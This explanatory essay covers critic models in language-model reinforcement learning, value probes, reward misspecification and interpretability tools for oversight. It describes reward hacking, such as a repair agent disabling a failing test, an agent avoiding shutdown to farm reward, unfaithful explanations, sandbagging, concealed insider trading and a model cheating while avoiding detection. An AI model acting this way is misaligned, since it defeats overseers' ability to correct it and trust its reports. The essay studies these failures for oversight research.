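In Shan and colleagues' method, GenAC, the critic writes out its reasoning before scoring a partial solution. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the model that wrote it and that model's recent success rate. The critic assesses the difficulty, checks for progress and mistakes, and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a value between 0 and 1.

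The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, mainly to keep its own reasoning to a manageable length. It then practises on partial solutions from the frozen actor. If the actor's final reward is r and the critic predicted v, the critic earns

1 − (r − v)²

Suppose the actor succeeds in 70% of attempts from some point. Predicting 0.7 gives the critic an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 1 gives it 0.70, so the critic does best by predicting the true probability of success. In the last stage, the actor and critic train together. GenAC learns from complete outcomes, without bootstrapping.

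After the imitation stage, the critic's mean squared error was 0.137, slightly worse than GPT-5's 0.129. Practice reduced it to 0.051. The finished critic picked the best of two continuations 71% of the time and the best of eight 33%. Its error was 20% lower than a scalar critic's on familiar problems and about 50% lower on harder competition problems and science questions.

The effect on the actor was smaller. The actor averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with a scalar critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. An overseer would be more interested in one example, in which the critic gave a solution 0.6 after a correct start and 0.1 after the actor dismissed a valid answer. In its reasoning, the critic identified that mistake.

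### A critic that answers in prose

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, replaced the number with text. In their method, NLAC, one language model plays every part, with a different prompt for each:

1. As the critic, the model predicts in a short summary how a session will continue after a given action.
2. To make a training target, the model combines what actually happened next with its own prediction of what will follow. Training moves the first summary towards this target.
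3. The model uses its prediction to write a critique of the action.
4. The model revises the action after reading the critique, and training makes it more likely to produce the revised action at the first attempt.

In the second step, NLAC bootstraps in words, which means it trains the prediction at one step towards a prediction from the next. ReVal does not do this. The method needs only single recorded steps, so NLAC can learn from a replay buffer.

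Hong and colleagues tested NLAC on the game 20 Questions and on simulated customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes database records and has to follow company rules. They trained the customer service agents only on retail cases.

| Success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model (%) | 20 Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
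| GRPO | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| NLAC, fresh data | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |
| NLAC, half fresh data and half from a buffer | 30.8 | 58 | 41 |

The version with a buffer did about as well as the one without, while generating half as many new samples. NLAC scored slightly below PPO on mathematics problems, which had only one step.

The trained critic's critiques predicted success less well than a scalar critic trained on outcomes from the same sessions. To compare them, another language model converted each critique into a probability. On retail cases, these probabilities explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 41% for the scalar critic and 18% for an untrained critic's critiques. On airline cases, the trained critiques almost matched the scalar critic, at 26% against 28%.

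### Whether the prose explains the value

GenAC's reward depends only on the final number it predicts. Suppose one critic writes that the agent has fixed the fault, another writes that it has disabled the failing test, and both predict 7 out of 10. They earn the same reward, so this stage of training doesn't favour the true account. The reasoning seems to improve GenAC's predictions, since they are better than those of scalar critics of the same size, but text can help a model calculate even if it doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means.

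Language models sometimes explain an answer without mentioning its real cause. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong one. Models that followed the star justified their choice from the content of the question and never mentioned the star. The researchers suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to whatever decided the answer.

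GenAC's reasoning comes before its score, so it can affect the score in a way that an explanation written afterwards can't. Researchers could test whether it does by removing the sentence about the test edit from the reasoning and having the critic score the session again. They could then remove the edit itself from the transcript and repeat the scoring. If only the second change lowered the score, the sentence would be a poor guide to what the score depended on.

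NLAC's critiques have a more direct role because the model reads them before revising its action. In a variant without revision, the model sampled several actions and learned from the one with the best critique. Success on retail tasks fell from 56% to 51% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 42% to 29% for a 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the content of the critiques matters, but the model also sees the session when it revises, so it may make improvements that weren't in the critique.

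Important details could also disappear as one summary feeds into another. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping the mention of a test edit, a summary written 20 steps before the edit would mention it only about 12% of the time. A summary that left out the edit could still correctly predict a high score. After training, the model acts without writing a critique first, so any critique an overseer requests is new text that may not match how the model chose its action.

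### Value signals in models without a critic

Language models may contain something like a value estimate even if they were not given a critic. To look for one, Xu and colleagues trained probes, small networks that take a larger network's activations as input, to predict whether an answer would be correct. After they removed most of the probes' inputs, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to make the prediction.

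They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had started its answer, the probes averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. This is a weak signal, since the length of the question alone gave 0.62. In further tests, AUROC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8.

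Other neurons tracked temporal-difference errors, and the researchers call them dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step in a solution, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical mistake. Using probes of these neurons to choose among the four candidate paragraphs raised accuracy to 72.3%. The researchers trained and evaluated the probes only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3, so the probes may miss a plan that raises the agent's chance of success in small steps.

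Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 75.2% to 37.0%, but had little effect on its recall of facts. When random neurons were set to zero instead, the mathematics score was 77.0%. These results don't show that the model uses a value estimate when generating text. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations, and that probes trained on other samples might select different neurons.

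In the mathematics tests, answers were rewarded exactly when they were correct, but a repair agent that can rig its tests can be rewarded for a repair that doesn't work. An overseer would want to know whether the neurons' activity tracks correctness or reward. Training a probe on honest repairs and then applying it to rigged ones would test this directly.

### Means and ends

A state can have a high value because it earns reward or because it leads to reward, and you can't tell which from the value alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a developer who confuses the two can get very bad results.

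The example has three states. An agent starts in a common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where every step gives a reward of −1. From there it can reach a goal state, which gives a reward of M, and then it returns to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

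The intermediate state has a reward of −1 per step but a high value because the goal is one step away. Relative to the common state, its value is about 97, and the goal's is about 99. Suppose a learned reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state instead of −1. The agent then gets more learned reward by staying there (5 per step) than by completing the full cycle (1.03 per step), so it stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

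With these numbers, the agent gets stuck even if the learned reward is 97% true reward and only 3% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Reward models can learn value from human comparisons. Someone who prefers a session in which the agent has just located the fault may be judging the agent's prospects, but standard reward learning treats the preference as a judgement of what the agent has already achieved. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward model rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there.

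They also describe a case in which people want an agent to shut down and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The agent can then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

Actor–critic training avoids the problem if the critic is accurate, because it uses changes in value instead of the value itself. Staying in the intermediate state gives a reward of −1, which is 1.97 below the average reward of 0.97, and leaves the value unchanged, so its advantage is −1.97. Moving to the goal has an advantage of 0. The actor therefore learns to move to the goal, even though the intermediate state has a high value.

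This distinction matters for DVPO (decoupled value policy optimization), a method that trains a value model in advance, freezes it and uses it in place of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues' result suggests that such a model is safer if the policy learns from changes in the model's estimates. A policy rewarded for being in high-value states could get stuck at the top of the ladder, and the frozen model's estimates would not adjust. DVPO would also give an overseer less information. An overseer with a separate reward model and critic can see which steps earned reward and which only made later reward more likely, but a value model alone combines the two.

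### Whose future a value describes

A value also depends on who will act next. Shan and colleagues think GPT-5 predicted poorly because it knew little about the model whose solutions it was judging. Its error was 0.164 without hints about that model's size and success rate, and 0.129 with them.

Off-policy data makes the problem worse because it comes from several policies. Suppose the engineers whose work was logged edited a test file only after privately working out the correct repair, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The critic would learn to predict success after a test file is edited, even if the edits contributed nothing. The rise from 0.30 to 0.72 would reflect the engineers' habits and be weak evidence of what the agent was going to do.

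A critic's values can also conflict with the behavior of the actor it helped to train, as happened in CoinRun. Developers who use PPO can release the actor without the critic. Outside auditors could then train a new critic on the released model's attempts, much as Shan and colleagues did with their frozen actor. The new critic could show how likely the model was to succeed from each point, but not which errors in the original critic had shaped the model's habits.

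### Detectors and the text they learn from

Overseers who lack a critic can still train detectors for particular kinds of behaviour, such as lying. But a detector trained on text the model didn't write may learn the wrong features. For example, it might learn to recognize false statements without learning what happens inside the model when it lies.

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a model's own lies would be better data for training lie detectors. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models, and fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. So training on text from other sources is not the only reason that detectors fail on new cases. But these detectors were fine-tuned models that answered a question, so the result may not apply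 to probes that read activations.

Probes have sometimes transferred well. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes probes trained on simple examples of instructed or role-played dishonesty. They achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in more realistic tests, including one in which a Llama model concealed insider trading.

But *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the AUROC of probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away. A value probe could similarly depend on a line like "all tests passed" in the transcript. It would then be least useful early in a session, when an overseer could still prevent a bad plan from being carried out.

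### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety work within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If critics do the same, their written reasoning will also become less useful to overseers.

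Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for reading activations. One copy of a model explains an activation in writing, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction closer to the original. This test is stricter than GenAC's because the explanation has to carry information about the activation, whereas GenAC's reasoning only has to lead to an accurate score.

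The explanations can still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret. Some describe details that never appeared in the transcript. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

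In one test, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had only other tools. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection, which a jump in value could not have revealed.

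Other tools take less compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear calculation per layer to show which concepts a model is representing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now make sense of most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, they might be able to trace a critic's estimate to the neurons that produced it.

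A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, so running it on every token of a long session would take too much compute. An overseer could use a critic's value estimates to choose which activations to explain. In the repair session, the overseer would translate the actor's and the critic's activations from when the value rose from 0.30 to 0.72, and check whether either explanation mentioned disabling the test. This would miss a plan that raised the value gradually, and nobody has yet shown that the autoencoder explains critics' activations well.
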